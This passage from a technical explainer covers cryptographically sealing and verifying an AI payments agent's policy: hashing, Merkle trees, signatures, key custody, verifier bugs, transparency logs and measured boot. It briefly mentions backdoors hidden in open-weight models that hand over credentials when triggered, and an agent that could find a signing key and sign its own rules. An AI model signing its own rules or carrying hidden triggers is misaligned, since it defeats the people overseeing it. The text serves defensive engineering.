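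The payments agent's policy file might contain "limit_eur" twice, first as 500 and then as 5000. If the director's viewer displays the first value and the enforcement point applies the last, she sees 500 but signs a limit of 5000. Canonicalising doesn't help if the parser has already discarded one copy. RFC 8785 forbids repeated keys, but the software has to check for them while reading the file.

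Bormann describes a clumsy but effective check for CBOR, which also works for JSON if the company stores the sealed file in canonical form. The verifier parses the file, canonicalises the result, compares it with the original bytes and rejects the file if they differ. This catches repeated keys, which disappear during parsing, and 0.0, which turns into 0. The canonical file is one long line that is unpleasant to read, so the director needs a formatted view. The viewer should produce it from the parsed data that the enforcement point will use.

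Text can also change before it reaches the canonicaliser. Version 3.6.2 of the same proxy decoded incoming data chunk by chunk, so an "é" split across two chunks became two replacement characters. The proxy then hashed the damaged text, so the digest in the record matched what the tool received, not what the agent had sent.

### What SHA-256 has to resist

Once the bytes are fixed, the difficulty of cheating depends on who is trying. A stranger who gets into the server and wants to replace the sealed policy with one that allows 50,000 euros needs a second preimage, which is a different file with the same digest. Finding one takes about 2^256 attempts.

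The person who drafts the policy has an easier task, because they can choose both files before anyone signs. They write a harmless policy and a harmful one, and vary each in ways no reader would notice, such as a synonym in the system prompt or a comma in a tool description. They then look for a collision, which is a harmless version and a harmful version with the same digest. With 2^128 versions of each policy there are 2^128 × 2^128 = 2^256 pairs, enough to expect about one match. The drafter gives the harmless file to the director, waits for her signature and installs the harmful one, which the same signature covers.

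The work falls from 2^256 to its square root, 2^128, which is still out of reach. A machine computing a billion billion digests a second would need about ten trillion years. Zhou's security analysis of agent certificates assumes that the attacker can't find collisions, which is reasonable for SHA-256.

The distinction matters for older hash functions, where collisions tend to become practical before second preimages. Researchers have produced MD5 collisions since 2004, but nobody has a practical way to find a second preimage. The download page for the *agent-manifest* software still lists an MD5 digest beside the SHA-256 one. The MD5 digest would probably stop a stranger from substituting a different package, but it would not stop an author who had prepared two packages with the same digest.

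Shortening a digest weakens it in the same two ways. Dashboards often show only the first eight characters, which hold 32 bits. A stranger could find another policy that matches them after about four billion attempts, which would take an ordinary computer minutes. An author who wants two policies to share those characters would need only about 65,000 versions of each. People can use the short form to refer to a policy, but software should compare all 64 characters.

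SHA3-256 offers the same resistance as SHA-256 but has a very different internal design, so it is a good reserve if somebody finds a flaw in SHA-256. BLAKE3 is faster on large files, but speed hardly matters for a policy of a few hundred bytes, and its designers aim for only 128-bit security against both collisions and second preimages.

### One hash or a tree

The simplest way to seal ten items is to put them in one file and hash it. This flat hash shows whether anything changed, but not which item. It also makes partial disclosure impossible, because anyone checking one item needs the whole file to recompute the digest. Zhou considers this acceptable within one organisation but a problem between companies, because the full list can reveal which proprietary tools an agent uses.

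A Merkle tree, which the Agent Manifest specification uses for an agent's document collection, allows more selective checks. Let h1 to h10 be the digests of the ten items, and let H(x, y) be the digest of x and y joined together:

```
Level 1:  a = H(h1,h2)  b = H(h3,h4)  c = H(h5,h6)  d = H(h7,h8)  e = H(h9,h10)
Level 2:  f = H(a,b)    g = H(c,d)    e moves up unchanged
Level 3:  k = H(f,g)    e moves up unchanged
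Root:     H(k,e)
```

Suppose item 3 is the tool list, and a supplier asks for proof that it belongs to the sealed policy. The company sends the tool list and the four sibling hashes h4, a, g and e. The supplier hashes the list to get h3, combines it with h4 to get b, continues through f and k to the root, and compares that root with the signed one. Each sibling hash is 32 bytes, so the proof takes 128 bytes. No item needs more than four sibling hashes, and items 9 and 10 need only two.

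The verifier can also use the tree to find which item changed, if the company kept the intermediate hashes from the day of approval. If the roots differ, the verifier compares k and e with their approved values. If k differs, the verifier compares f and g next, and continues down the branch that doesn't match until it reaches the altered item.

With only ten items, a plain list of digests works nearly as well as a tree. The company hashes each item, puts the ten digests in a file and seals the file. Proving one item then takes the nine other digests, or 288 bytes, and it is easy to see which item has changed. The Agent Manifest file works this way at its top level, with a separate digest for each item it covers. Trees are more useful for large collections. For a million documents, the list of digests would be 32 megabytes, while a tree proof needs only 20 sibling hashes, or 640 bytes.

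When building a tree, some programs pair a leftover item with a copy of itself, so a list of three items has the same root as a list of four in which the last item appears twice. Someone might also pass off an intermediate hash as an item. Many designs prevent this by adding one byte before hashing an item and a different byte before hashing an intermediate node. Attested Intelligence leaves out these markers and signs the number of items together with the root, so a shortened tree fails the check.

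Building the tree can also be slow. Until version 3.6.6, the company's software rebuilt the entire tree for every record it exported. Exporting 1,000 records took 2.8 seconds and exporting 4,000 took 43.8 seconds, and the proxy handled no tool calls during an export. The new version builds the tree once and takes all the proofs from it.

### Hiding a value that is easy to guess

The company may want to prove to its suppliers that a payment limit exists and stays the same, without telling fraudsters what it is. Publishing only the digest of {"limit_eur":500} is not enough to hide the limit. Nobody can run SHA-256 backwards, but if the limit is a whole number of euros between 1 and 100,000, an outsider with a laptop can hash all 100,000 possibilities in less than a second and see which digest matches.

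Hashing the whole policy instead of the limit alone barely helps hide the limit if the rest of the policy is known. If the only unknowns are a limit of up to 100,000 euros and an approval threshold below it, there are about five billion combinations. A program computing ten million digests a second can try them all in less than ten minutes. The system prompt is far too long to guess, but someone with a leaked copy could use an unsalted digest to confirm it is genuine.

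The remedy is a salt, a long random value that goes into the hash with the secret:

commitment = SHA-256(canon({"limit_eur": 500, "salt": r}))

Here the salt r consists of 64 random hexadecimal characters, or 256 bits. An outsider who guesses 500 correctly still can't confirm it without r. To prove the limit to an auditor later, the company hands over the value and the salt, and the auditor recomputes the digest. The company can't claim afterwards that the limit was 5,000, because it would need a second pair of value and salt with the same digest. Like the dishonest policy author, it chooses both pairs itself, so finding a match takes about 2^128 attempts.

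Merkle trees need salts for the same reason. The proof for the tool list includes h4, and if item 4 is an unsalted payment limit, the supplier can work out the limit from h4. Each item should have its own salt, because if they shared one, opening a single item would expose every other value that is easy to guess. Unlike the salts in password databases, these have to stay secret, and the company must store them as carefully as the policy. If it loses one, it can no longer prove what the commitment contains.

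Using a fresh salt for each version of the policy also hides whether the limit changed between versions. If suppliers need to see such changes, the company can keep the same salt until the limit changes and then replace it. Reusing the old salt after a change would let anyone who had learned it and the old limit search for the new limit.

With a salted commitment, the company must reveal the exact limit to prove anything about it. Zhou's alternative uses BBS+ signatures, which let an agent prove that its certificate is valid and meets a stated condition without showing the full contents. A supplier could then learn only that the limit is below 1,000 euros. Zhou's basic design takes about 97 microseconds to verify, and the enhanced version, which combines BBS+ with a zero-knowledge proof about the model's behaviour, takes 13.8 milliseconds. Both are fast enough for most purposes, but they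 are much harder to implement and audit than a salt and a hash.

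## Signing the artifact and protecting the key

An engineer who changes the payments agent's limit can also replace the stored digest, but can't forge the finance director's signature on the new one. NIST's *Module-Lattice-Based Digital Signature Standard* (2024) notes that the signer also can't easily deny the signature later, so the company can show it to a third party as evidence. That holds only if the director keeps her private key secret and the verifier knows that the public key is hers.

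### Four signature schemes

Agent Manifest and the Attested Governance Artifact software both use Ed25519 by default. It works with points on an elliptic curve. Multiplying a point by a whole number is quick, but no ordinary computer can feasibly work out the number from the result. Let B be a fixed public point. The private key yields a secret number a, and the public key is the point A = a·B. To sign a message M, the software computes:

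```
r = H(second secret from the private key, M)
R = r·B
k = H(R, A, M)
S = r + k·a    (modulo the number of distinct multiples of B)
```

The signature is the pair (R, S). The verifier recomputes k and accepts if S·B = R + k·A. A genuine signature passes because S·B = (r + k·a)·B = r·B + k·(a·B) = R + k·A. Changing one byte of M changes k, so the two sides are no longer equal, and nobody can compute a new S without the secret scalar a.

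ECDSA with the P-256 curve relies on the same kind of mathematical problem as Ed25519, and smart cards and older hardware support it more widely. Each ECDSA signature needs a fresh secret number. If the software uses the same number for two different messages, anyone can calculate the private key from the two signatures, which is how hackers obtained Sony's signing key for the PlayStation 3 in 2010. Ed25519 avoids this by deriving the number from the private key and the message.

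A large quantum computer could use Peter Shor's 1994 algorithm to find a from A, and so forge signatures in both schemes. In August 2024 NIST approved two alternatives that it believes would resist such a machine. ML-DSA, specified in FIPS 204, relies on the difficulty of recovering a secret from linear equations with small errors. SLH-DSA, specified in FIPS 205, is the more conservative choice because it relies only on the strength of a hash function, but its signatures are larger.

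The sizes below come from the standards, and Open Quantum Safe's *ML-DSA* lists the same sizes for ML-DSA-65. The standards don't specify speeds, so the times are rough figures for optimised software on a laptop.

| Scheme | Public key | Signature | Time to sign | Time to verify | Resists quantum computers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ed25519 | 32 bytes | 64 bytes | under 0.1 ms | about 0.1 ms | No |
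| ECDSA P-256 | 64 bytes | 64 bytes | under 0.1 ms | about 0.1 ms | No |
| ML-DSA-65 | 1,952 bytes | 3,309 bytes | 0.1 to 1 ms | about 0.1 ms | Believed to |
| SLH-DSA-SHA2-128s | 32 bytes | 7,856 bytes | 0.2 to 2 seconds | about 1 ms | Believed to |

The SLH-DSA row shows the variant with the smallest signatures. A faster variant signs in tens of milliseconds, but its signatures are 17,088 bytes. The compact variant in the same security category as ML-DSA-65 has signatures of 16,224 bytes.

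This matters little for a policy that the director signs about four times a year and the enforcement point reads at start-up, but it matters more for software that signs every action. Help Net Security's *Asqav* describes an open-source toolkit that attaches an ML-DSA-65 signature to each action an agent takes. At 10,000 actions a day, the signatures alone total 33 megabytes, compared with 0.64 megabytes for Ed25519.

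### Two signatures on one file

Agent Manifest also has a hybrid profile, in which the issuer signs the same bytes with both Ed25519 and ML-DSA-65 and the verifier requires both signatures. The two signatures total 3,373 bytes. A forger would have to break both schemes, so the file stays protected if a quantum computer breaks Ed25519 or someone finds a flaw in ML-DSA, which is much newer and has had less scrutiny.

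This protection disappears if the verifier accepts either signature alone, because an attacker can then forge the weaker one and delete the other. The manifest has a signed field that names the profile, but someone who can forge an Ed25519 signature can also rewrite that field and sign the result. The verifier therefore needs its own setting that requires both signatures, stored with the pinned keys.

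A 90-day artifact rarely needs a hybrid signature. A forged signature is useful only while somebody still accepts the key, whereas encrypted data can be recorded now and decrypted in fifteen years. To forge the signature on an artifact that expires in March 2027, an attacker would need a large quantum computer by then, and nothing public suggests that anyone will have one. There are two exceptions. The first is when the public key sits in a device that the company can't update for ten years, because the key then far outlives the artifact. The second is when the company may have to show an auditor in 2036 which rules applied in 2026, because by then someone with a quantum computer could forge an artifact dated 2026. A timestamp made in 2026 also helps in the second case, as long as it is quantum-resistant.

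A verifier can check a hybrid signature only if it supports the format. Attested Intelligence's published verifier, aga-verify, doesn't, so it reports a hybrid bundle as FAILED, and a reader might suspect tampering. The company's reference verifiers avoid this confusion by returning a separate code for an unsupported format.

### What the signature has to cover

A signature protects only the bytes that went into it. For the payments agent, the director might sign this:

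```
{
  "type": "sealed-policy",
  "format": 1,
  "system": "payments-agent/production",
  "policy_version": 7,
  "not_before": "2026-12-01T00:00:00Z",
  "not_after": "2027-03-01T00:00:00Z",
  "policy_digest": "sha256:…",
  "on_mismatch": "refuse_payments"
}
```

The type field prevents anyone from presenting another document she signed, such as a budget approval, as a policy. The verifier uses the format number to determine how to read the rest. Without the system's identity, an engineer could copy a test agent's artifact to the production server, and the signature would still verify. That artifact may set a limit of 50,000 euros because the test agent handles play money. The policy version guards against rollback. The start date lets her sign new rules before they take effect, and the end date forces a review. The policy digest ties these fields to the rules themselves.

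The action to take on a mismatch needs to be sealed, like the policy's enforcement mode, because otherwise an engineer could quietly change "refuse_payments" to "log_only". The example in *Agent Manifest SDK* signs the agent's identity, the issuer, the issue and expiry times and the signature profile. It has no field for this action, so an organisation that follows the example would have to put the action in the sealed policy.

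Unsigned fields can mislead people even when the software ignores them. In Attested Intelligence's evidence bundles, no signature covers the top-level bundle ID, schema version or policy reference, and the verifiers don't check them. An auditor who wants to know which policy applied should read the policy digest inside each signed record, since anyone could have edited the top-level reference.

An envelope is a standard way to package the content with its signature. Three are common:

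- DSSE, short for Dead Simple Signing Envelope, signs the exact bytes of the content together with its type and the lengths of both. The verifier doesn't need to canonicalise anything before checking the signature.
- JWS, or JSON Web Signature, is the format behind most web login tokens. It has the widest software support, but its header names the algorithm, and some early libraries accepted a token whose header said "none". The verifier should fix the algorithm in advance.
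- COSE is the equivalent for CBOR data. It has a protected header, which the signature covers, and an unprotected header, which it doesn't.

*ML-DSA for JOSE and COSE* (Prorock and Steele, 2026) registered the three ML-DSA variants for both JWS and COSE, so both can now hold quantum-resistant signatures as well. DSSE suits the payments policy best because the policy is a JSON file that one party writes and others only read. COSE makes more sense if the company wants to use the SCITT logs described below.

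### Who holds the key

The person who approves the rules, in this company the finance director, should also control the key that signs them. If the team that runs the agent held the key, the engineer with the backlog could sign a 5,000-euro limit in a minute, and the seal would record his shortcut as approved policy. If the key were on the agent's machine, an agent that could read files or run commands might find it and sign its own rules.

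A machine that records the agent's actions also needs a key, which should be a separate one. Attested Intelligence's proxy signs a record of each decision with a gateway key, which the operator can supply through an environment variable, a setting that a program passes to the programs it starts. Before version 3.6.5, the proxy passed this variable to the tool server it supervised, so a malicious tool could have read the key and signed false records of its own calls. The company warns that the fix doesn't separate file or machine privileges, so a tool running under the same account may still be able to read the key from disk.

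A hardware security module (HSM) is a device that generates a private key, stores it and signs with it internally. The key never leaves the device, so a thief who copies the entire server still doesn't get it. Smart cards and USB tokens are cheaper versions. Cloud HSMs can also issue a signed statement that a key was generated inside the device and can't be exported, according to Unmitigated Risk's *Attestation, What It Really Proves and Why Everyone Is About to Care*. Elsewhere, the blog points out that outsiders can almost never inspect the software inside an HSM, and that certification often doesn't cover the parts where failures happen. Buyers therefore largely have to trust the manufacturer.

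An HSM doesn't stop somebody from misusing a key that stays inside it. In October 2026, attackers stole more than $6.3 billion in digital assets from Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. According to The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026), they infected an employee's computer through a fake recruitment process in September. On 20 October they used that computer and an internal AI tool to take over two engineers' devices, one of which had permission to deploy software containers. Nine days later they deployed their own container and launched the theft from it.

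Binance found no evidence that its wallets' private keys had leaked. Trail of Bits' *After Binance, check what your signing systems can approve* (2026) explains that the attackers didn't need the keys, because a compromised server with permission to request signatures can obtain valid ones without extracting the key. For some wallets, the attackers got the signing service to approve a standing instruction that gave control to their own code. They could then transfer money repeatedly, including money deposited after the first theft, without another signature.

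A signed policy is a standing instruction of the same kind. If the finance director signed a policy with the wrong limit, it would authorise every payment made under that limit for 90 days. But her key is easier to protect than Binance's. An exchange has to sign transfers around the clock, so its servers need access to the key. The director signs only four times a year, so she can keep her key on a USB token in a drawer, where no server can use it.

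The director still has to know what she is signing. The security firm recommends checking the details of a request through an independent system, and making sure that a general interface for signing digests can't bypass the rules. A token that receives only a 32-byte digest can't distinguish a limit of 500 euros from one of 50,000, and will sign either. The director should therefore open the policy on a computer that the agent's team doesn't control, read the changes from version 6, and let that computer calculate the digest. A token that requires a PIN and a physical touch for each signature prevents malware from signing a second file in the background.

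Another option is to generate a key for a single signature and destroy it immediately afterwards, so there is no key left to steal. Santesson and Housley (2026) propose this in *One Signature Certificates*, a draft internet standard in which a certificate ties the key to the signer and to the signed content. The risk then shifts to the service that issues the certificates, because anyone who can log in to it as the director can have a new key certified in her name. A company may also want more than one person to sign, and it will eventually need to replace keys, which raises separate questions about amending the rules.

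### A key that comes with the file

Many signed files include the public key for checking the signature. This is convenient, but a verifier that trusts the enclosed key will accept a policy from an attacker who signs it with their own key and puts the matching public key in the file. The check succeeds, but it shows only that the signature matches the enclosed key.

The JWS header can include a public key. Until 2018, Cisco's node-jose library used that key to check the signature, so anyone could forge a login token by signing it with their own key.

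The remedy is a pinned key, but delivering it is hard. Obenour (2026), in *Best practices for signature verifcation*, replies to Simon Josefsson, a developer who thinks newer signing tools distribute public keys worse than PGP, the email encryption system of the 1990s. Josefsson thinks PGP's long-standing trouble with distribution may come from at least attempting it. For a few suppliers, the company can print the key in the contract or have the director read it out over the phone. With thousands of verifiers, someone could give different keys to different people. Signal, a messaging app, addresses this with one global map from phone numbers to public keys. Each user's app periodically checks that the map lists only that user's own devices. Trail of Bits (2026), which built one of the system's three independent auditors, says that showing everyone the same map makes a substituted key harder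 to hide.

Even a correctly delivered key gives no protection if the software drops it. An earlier description of the Attested Intelligence server lists pinned issuer keys among its defences. The company's verifiers do take an expected key through an option called --pubkey, and without the option they report that a file is internally consistent but that no key was pinned. In September 2026 the company documented several cases in which a user supplied the option and still got this weaker check, with a success code. These are the results for aga-verify:

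| What the user supplies | Up to version 2.2.2 | Version 2.2.3 |
|---|---|---|
| No --pubkey option | Success, integrity only | Success, integrity only |
| --pubkey with nothing after it | Success, integrity only | Usage error |
| --pubkey=KEY, with an equals sign | Success, integrity only | Refused |
| A well-formed key that doesn't match | Failure | Failure |

The most likely accident is an empty option. Suppose an automated script runs the verifier with "--pubkey $KEY", and somebody renames KEY in the settings. The shell then inserts nothing, and the old verifier treats the option as absent and accepts a file that an attacker signed with their own key. The verifier prints that no key was pinned, but scripts usually check only the exit code.

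Other programs from the company had related faults. Up to version 3.6.4, the server's built-in verifier treated some malformed keys as if no key had been supplied and returned VERIFIED, with a separate field showing that nothing was pinned. The Go and Python reference verifiers did the same with any key that wasn't 64 lowercase hexadecimal characters. Version 3.6.5 of the server fails the check when the supplied key is malformed, but the company says that its other verifiers keep their documented behaviour. Anyone assessing a supplier that "uses the AGA verifier" therefore also needs to know the program's name and version.

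In version 2.2.3, the verifier still returns a success code when no key is supplied. This is defensible, because checking a file for accidental damage is useful, but the word "verified" can lead people to think the check covers more than that. An organisation can test its own setup by running the verifier once with a wrong key; if the check passes, the verifier isn't using the key.

A pinned key can also become useless after a restart, because the company's gateway creates a new signing key each time by default. A key that an auditor pins on Monday may not match Tuesday's records. The operator can set a permanent key instead, but before version 3.5.0 the proxy ignored that setting without a warning.

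### Proving the date and exposing a second version

The issuer enters the dates in an artifact and can backdate them. A company whose agent paid a fraudster in December could write a stricter policy in January, date it 1 December and sign it with the genuine key. The artifact would pass every check described so far.

A trusted timestamp makes this much harder. Under RFC 3161, an internet standard from 2001, the company sends a timestamp authority the digest of the signed artifact, but not the policy. The authority adds the current time, signs the two together and returns the result. If the timestamp is dated 30 November, the artifact existed by then, unless the authority lied or lost control of its own key. The company should timestamp the complete signed file, because a timestamp on the policy alone doesn't show that the director had signed it by that date.

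To link the date to the run, the agent's first record can include the digest of the timestamp. Nobody could have known that value before the authority signed, so the record must have been made after the seal. This can't rule out an earlier run that the company didn't record.

Timestamps don't stop a company from preparing two policies. It could get timestamps on the same afternoon for one policy with a 500-euro limit and another with a 5,000-euro limit, then run the agent under the looser one and show auditors the stricter one. Both timestamps would be genuine, and the timestamping authority would have no reason to compare them.

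A transparency log addresses this by putting all the entries in one place. Rekor, the log of the open-source signing project Sigstore, stores them as the leaves of a Merkle tree that only grows, and the log's operator signs the root. An inclusion proof uses the tree's sibling hashes, explained in the previous section, to show that an entry is in the log. A consistency proof shows that yesterday's tree is the beginning of today's, so nobody has removed or rewritten an old entry. Newer versions of Rekor leave the dating to a timestamp authority, so the log and the authority are used together.

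The Agent Manifest software offers Rekor logging for manifests, and its own download package is logged in Rekor as entry 1,723,088,850. The entry ties the package's digest to an exact version of the source code and to the automated workflow that published it. It contains no person's key, so it shows which build process produced the package but not who approved it. It also marks the source repository as private, so at that time an outsider could see the version's identifier but couldn't read the code.

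An internet standard for such logs has also existed since June 2026. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) defines SCITT, in which an issuer submits a signed statement to a transparency service. The service checks the statement against a registration policy, adds it to the log and returns a signed proof of registration. The issuer attaches this proof in the unprotected COSE header because it doesn't exist until after the statement is signed. Birkholz and colleagues compare the process to notarisation. Like a notary, who doesn't guarantee that a document is true, the service doesn't judge whether a limit of 500 euros is sensible.

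Suppose the company registers its policy version 7 and secretly signs another version 7 with the higher limit. If the bank accepts payments only under a policy with a valid proof of registration, the company has to log the secret version too. Anyone who searches the log for this agent then finds two conflicting policies. The search works because each SCITT statement can name its subject, so the bank should also check that the subject is exactly "payments-agent/production". Otherwise the company could register the secret version under a name that nobody monitors.

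If only the company's own enforcement point checks the policy, the company can disable the registration requirement and keep the secret version out of the log. The log exposes a second version only if someone outside the company's control requires proof of registration and someone reads the entries.

The log's operator could also cheat by showing one tree to the bank and another to the auditors. Birkholz and colleagues call this equivocation. To detect it, the bank and the auditors have to compare the signed roots they received, or rely on independent parties to do so. They also need the log's public key from a trusted source, because a proof of registration is itself only a signature.

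The company can publish without revealing the policy by registering a salted digest or encrypting the statement, because the transparency service doesn't need to read it. Competitors could still see how often the rules change.

### Signed model files

Signing is further along for model weights than for any other part of an AI system. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, maintains a common format called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues presented it in June 2025 in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, on behalf of contributors from Google, HiddenLayer and NVIDIA.

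A large model usually consists of many files, including weights, settings and the table used to split text into tokens. As Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains, the signing software hashes each file and writes a manifest that lists each file's path and hash. The issuer signs the manifest instead of the files, which may add up to hundreds of gigabytes. The verifier hashes the downloaded files again and compares the results with the manifest. It should also reject files that aren't in the manifest, because an added settings file can change how a model behaves even if the weights stay the same.

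OpenSSF provides a library and a command-line tool for signing models in any format. The signer can use an ordinary key pair, a certificate or Sigstore, and the hashing method and file format are the same in each case. With Sigstore, the verifier pins an identity, such as a company's release account, instead of a key. Maruseac recommends verifying a model when someone uploads it to a model hub, when a team selects it for deployment, and when it becomes the basis for another model.

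According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company, which is the most important user so far, has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped write the specification, describes both NGC and Google's model hub Kaggle as "actively adopting" it, which is a weaker claim than saying that every model there is signed. In November 2025 the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, published *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), which explains how to introduce model signing in stages. OASIS Open's announcement, *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks* (2025), treats the speed of adoption as the only open question. That is optimistic, because a signature has no effect until the people who download a model check it, and publication counts and catalogue sizes don't show how many do.

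OMS signatures show that a model's files are the ones the publisher signed, but not that the model is safe, that its training data was clean or that a particular server has loaded it. Maruseac describes signatures for datasets as a next step, with other artifacts and metadata to follow. A company that runs a signed model itself can copy the manifest's digest into its own sealed artifact, so that the director's signature covers the model as well as the payment rules. The payments company can't do this because it rents its model.

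## Checking the seal before the system starts

Once the finance director has signed version 7, a program has to check it. The best time is at start-up, before the payments agent has read an invoice, and the best place is the enforcement point. A complete check has six steps:

1. Fetch the signed artifact, the policy and the director's revocation list, which names the artifacts and keys she has withdrawn. The pinned key doesn't come with them, because it is already on the machine.
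2. Verify the artifact's signature against the pinned key, then check that its type is "sealed-policy" and its system is "payments-agent/production".
3. Check that the current time falls between the start and end dates, and that neither the artifact nor the key is on the revocation list.
4. Measure what the enforcement point has actually loaded, including the limits, the prompt template, the tools' code and the network settings.
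5. Compare the resulting digest with the reference value in the artifact.
6. Start the agent if every check succeeded. Otherwise, refuse to start it and record which check failed.

The Coalition for Secure AI advises users of signed files to decide whether they trust the signer before they validate the signature. The program also has to do its checks in the right order. If an intruder changes the artifact's on_mismatch field to "log_only", the signature no longer verifies, but a program that reads that field before checking the signature would log the failure and start the agent anyway. The program's built-in default must therefore be to refuse to start the agent, and an unverified file must not be able to change that default.

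Revocation requires a choice between security and availability. If the server with the revocation list is down, the enforcement point can either refuse to start the agent or accept a copy of the list up to 24 hours old. If it accepts the copy, a policy that the director withdraws at noon could still pass until noon the next day. If each payment is limited to 500 euros, the company may prefer to take that risk. The list needs its own signature and date, or an intruder could supply an old copy. The enforcement point should also compare version numbers at this stage to help prevent rollback.

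*AI-BOM at Admission* (Mikhalev, 2026) describes a working gate of this kind for Kubernetes, software that runs containers on a cluster of machines. Before the cluster loads a model, the gate checks that the model comes from an internal registry under an exact digest and carries the operator's signature. It also requires a signed bill of materials that declares an Apache 2.0 or MIT licence. Although one model was signed with the trusted key, the cluster refused it because its bill of materials gave the licence as GPL version 3 only.

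Each of Mikhalev's test runs submits one valid model and six with planted faults, and each faulty one has to fail on the rule it breaks. If an expired test artifact also has a damaged signature, its rejection doesn't show that the date check works. The payments company could keep a similar set of bad artifacts: one expired, one signed with the wrong key, one from the test agent, and one with a single digit changed in the limit.

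Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) propose putting such gates before training and fine-tuning as well as deployment, because developers rarely use cryptography to tie their claims about a model's data and build to the model itself.

Testing the agent's behaviour at start-up, for example by submitting a 620-euro invoice, is useful but can't replace the measurement. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) quotes guidance from Microsoft and NVIDIA: "No volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves". ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in an open-weight Qwen model that made it hand over project credentials when triggered. A tester who doesn't know the trigger would probably see only normal behaviour. In an experiment, Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted a backdoor by changing about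 0.02% of a model's parameters. A digest exposes a change to even one parameter, but not a backdoor that the publisher added before signing.

### Checking one copy and running another

Suppose the company writes the check as a separate script. At six in the morning, the script hashes /etc/payments/policy.json, gets a match and reports success. The enforcement point then starts, but its start command points to /srv/payments/policy.json, a copy in which the engineer with the backlog has raised the limit to 5,000 euros. The agent pays under the wrong limit all day, even though the file the script checked did match the seal.

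The same thing can happen with only one file. An environment variable such as LIMIT_EUR=5000 may override the value in the file after the script has hashed it. Someone can also swap the file between the check and the load, which programmers call a time-of-check to time-of-use fault. Similarly, a container label such as "latest" can point to one image during the check and another at launch. Mikhalev's gate avoids this by accepting only container names that contain the image's digest.

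To fix this, the enforcement point itself should measure the data it will use. It reads the file into memory once, applies any environment variables and command-line options, writes the resulting settings in canonical form and hashes them. It then enforces those same settings without opening the file again. An override therefore changes the digest, and a second copy of the file has no effect unless the enforcement point loads it, which also changes the digest.

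This still relies on the enforcement point's own program. An engineer with full control of the server could install a version that skips steps 2 to 5 and reports success. The company can restrict access rights to make this difficult for its staff, but its bank, which may not trust the company at all, has no reason to believe a report from the company's software. Adding a second program to check the first would not solve this, because somebody would then have to check the second.

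### Measured boot

Measured boot starts the chain of checks in hardware. Most business computers contain a trusted platform module (TPM), a security chip with special registers called platform configuration registers, or PCRs. Software can only extend these registers, using this rule:

```
PCR_new = H(PCR_old || measurement)
```

H is the chip's hash function, and || joins two strings of bytes. When the machine starts, the register contains a known value P0, usually all zeros. Code in read-only memory hashes the bootloader, the program that loads the operating system, and extends the register with its digest m1. Only then does the bootloader run. It hashes the kernel, the core of the operating system, and extends the register with that digest, m2:

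```
P1 = H(P0 || m1)
P2 = H(P1 || m2) = H(H(P0 || m1) || m2)
```

If an attacker alters the bootloader, the code in read-only memory measures m1′ instead of m1, so the register contains P1′ = H(P0 || m1′) when the altered bootloader takes over. The bootloader can record a false measurement of the kernel, but it can't undo the measurement of itself. It would have to find a value x such that H(P1′ || x) = P2 to produce the expected P2, which takes about 2^256 attempts. Restarting the machine clears the register, but the code in read-only memory then measures the altered bootloader again.

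The payments company can also have measured start-up software extend the register with the policy digest d, giving P3 = H(P2 || d). A policy with a 5,000-euro limit would produce a different P3.

Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues use the same chain of read-only memory, bootloader and kernel as an example in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334). They point out that a TPM doesn't collect measurements itself, so another component has to supply them. Nothing measures the first component in the chain, so somebody, usually the manufacturer, has to vouch for it as a root of trust. If that component reports false digests, the register can contain the expected value even on a compromised machine.

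A verifier also needs to know which values to expect. NVIDIA's *Reference Integrity Manifest* lists reference hashes for the four levels of boot firmware on one of its network adapters. Every firmware update changes some of these hashes, so a company has to get the new values before installing it, or healthy machines will fail the check.

### The older meaning of sealing

A TPM can encrypt a secret so that only that chip can decrypt it, and only while its registers contain chosen values. This is also called sealing, and is the older sense of the term. For the payments agent, the secret could be the password for the company's bank account, and the required register value could be P3. When software requests the password, the chip compares the register with P3 and returns the password only if they are equal. Windows protects the keys of encrypted disks this way, which is why users may have to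 enter a recovery key after a firmware update.

If the engineer raises the limit and restarts the machine, the register ends up with a different value. The chip then withholds the password, so the agent can't pay anyone, even if no person or program has noticed the change.

A signature on the policy file is evidence of who approved the rules, but it doesn't stop anyone from using an altered policy. A TPM will seal a password to the measurements of any policy, approved or not, so somebody still has to verify the director's signature before choosing P3.

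"Sealed artifact" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. *Trusted Artifact Provenance (TAP)* (Nikolaichuk, 2026), an individual's draft, uses the term for encrypted data on untrusted storage, whereas the director's sealed artifact is a signed file that an auditor can open. A buyer whose supplier "seals" its policies should find out whether the supplier signs them, encrypts them, or both.

The company has to reseal the password after every approved change to the measured software or the policy, and it needs a backup in case the TPM chip fails. The chip also can't take the password back after releasing it. But start-up software can extend the register again as soon as it has the password, so that programs that start later can't get it from the chip.

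### A report for someone who distrusts the operator

A TPM that withholds a password protects the company, but the bank needs evidence it can check from outside. The TPM can provide this by signing its register values. On an ordinary server, though, an administrator can still change programs in memory after start-up. A trusted execution environment blocks much of that access. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX isolate a whole virtual machine from its host computer and encrypt the virtual machine's memory.

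Contrast, made by Edgeless Systems, runs containers in isolated virtual machines. When a virtual machine launches, the processor measures its initial memory, including the kernel, the kernel's start-up options and the small file system the machine starts from. The processor includes this measurement in a signed report, and outsiders can check the signing key against the chip maker's published keys.

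If the payments agent's enforcement point runs in such a virtual machine, the bank can check it as follows:

1. The bank's verifier sends a nonce N, a fresh random number.
2. The virtual machine requests a report from the processor and passes on N.
3. The processor returns a signed report containing the launch measurement M, the policy digest d and N.
4. The verifier checks the signature and confirms that N is the number it just sent. It then compares M and d with their reference values.

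```
report = (M, d, N), Sign(chip's private key, (M, d, N))
```

The nonce prevents the company from reusing last month's report, but it doesn't show that the measurements are recent. Birkholz and colleagues explain that a matching nonce shows only that the report was signed after the verifier chose the nonce, and that the values in it may be much older. M describes the virtual machine at launch, which may have been weeks ago.

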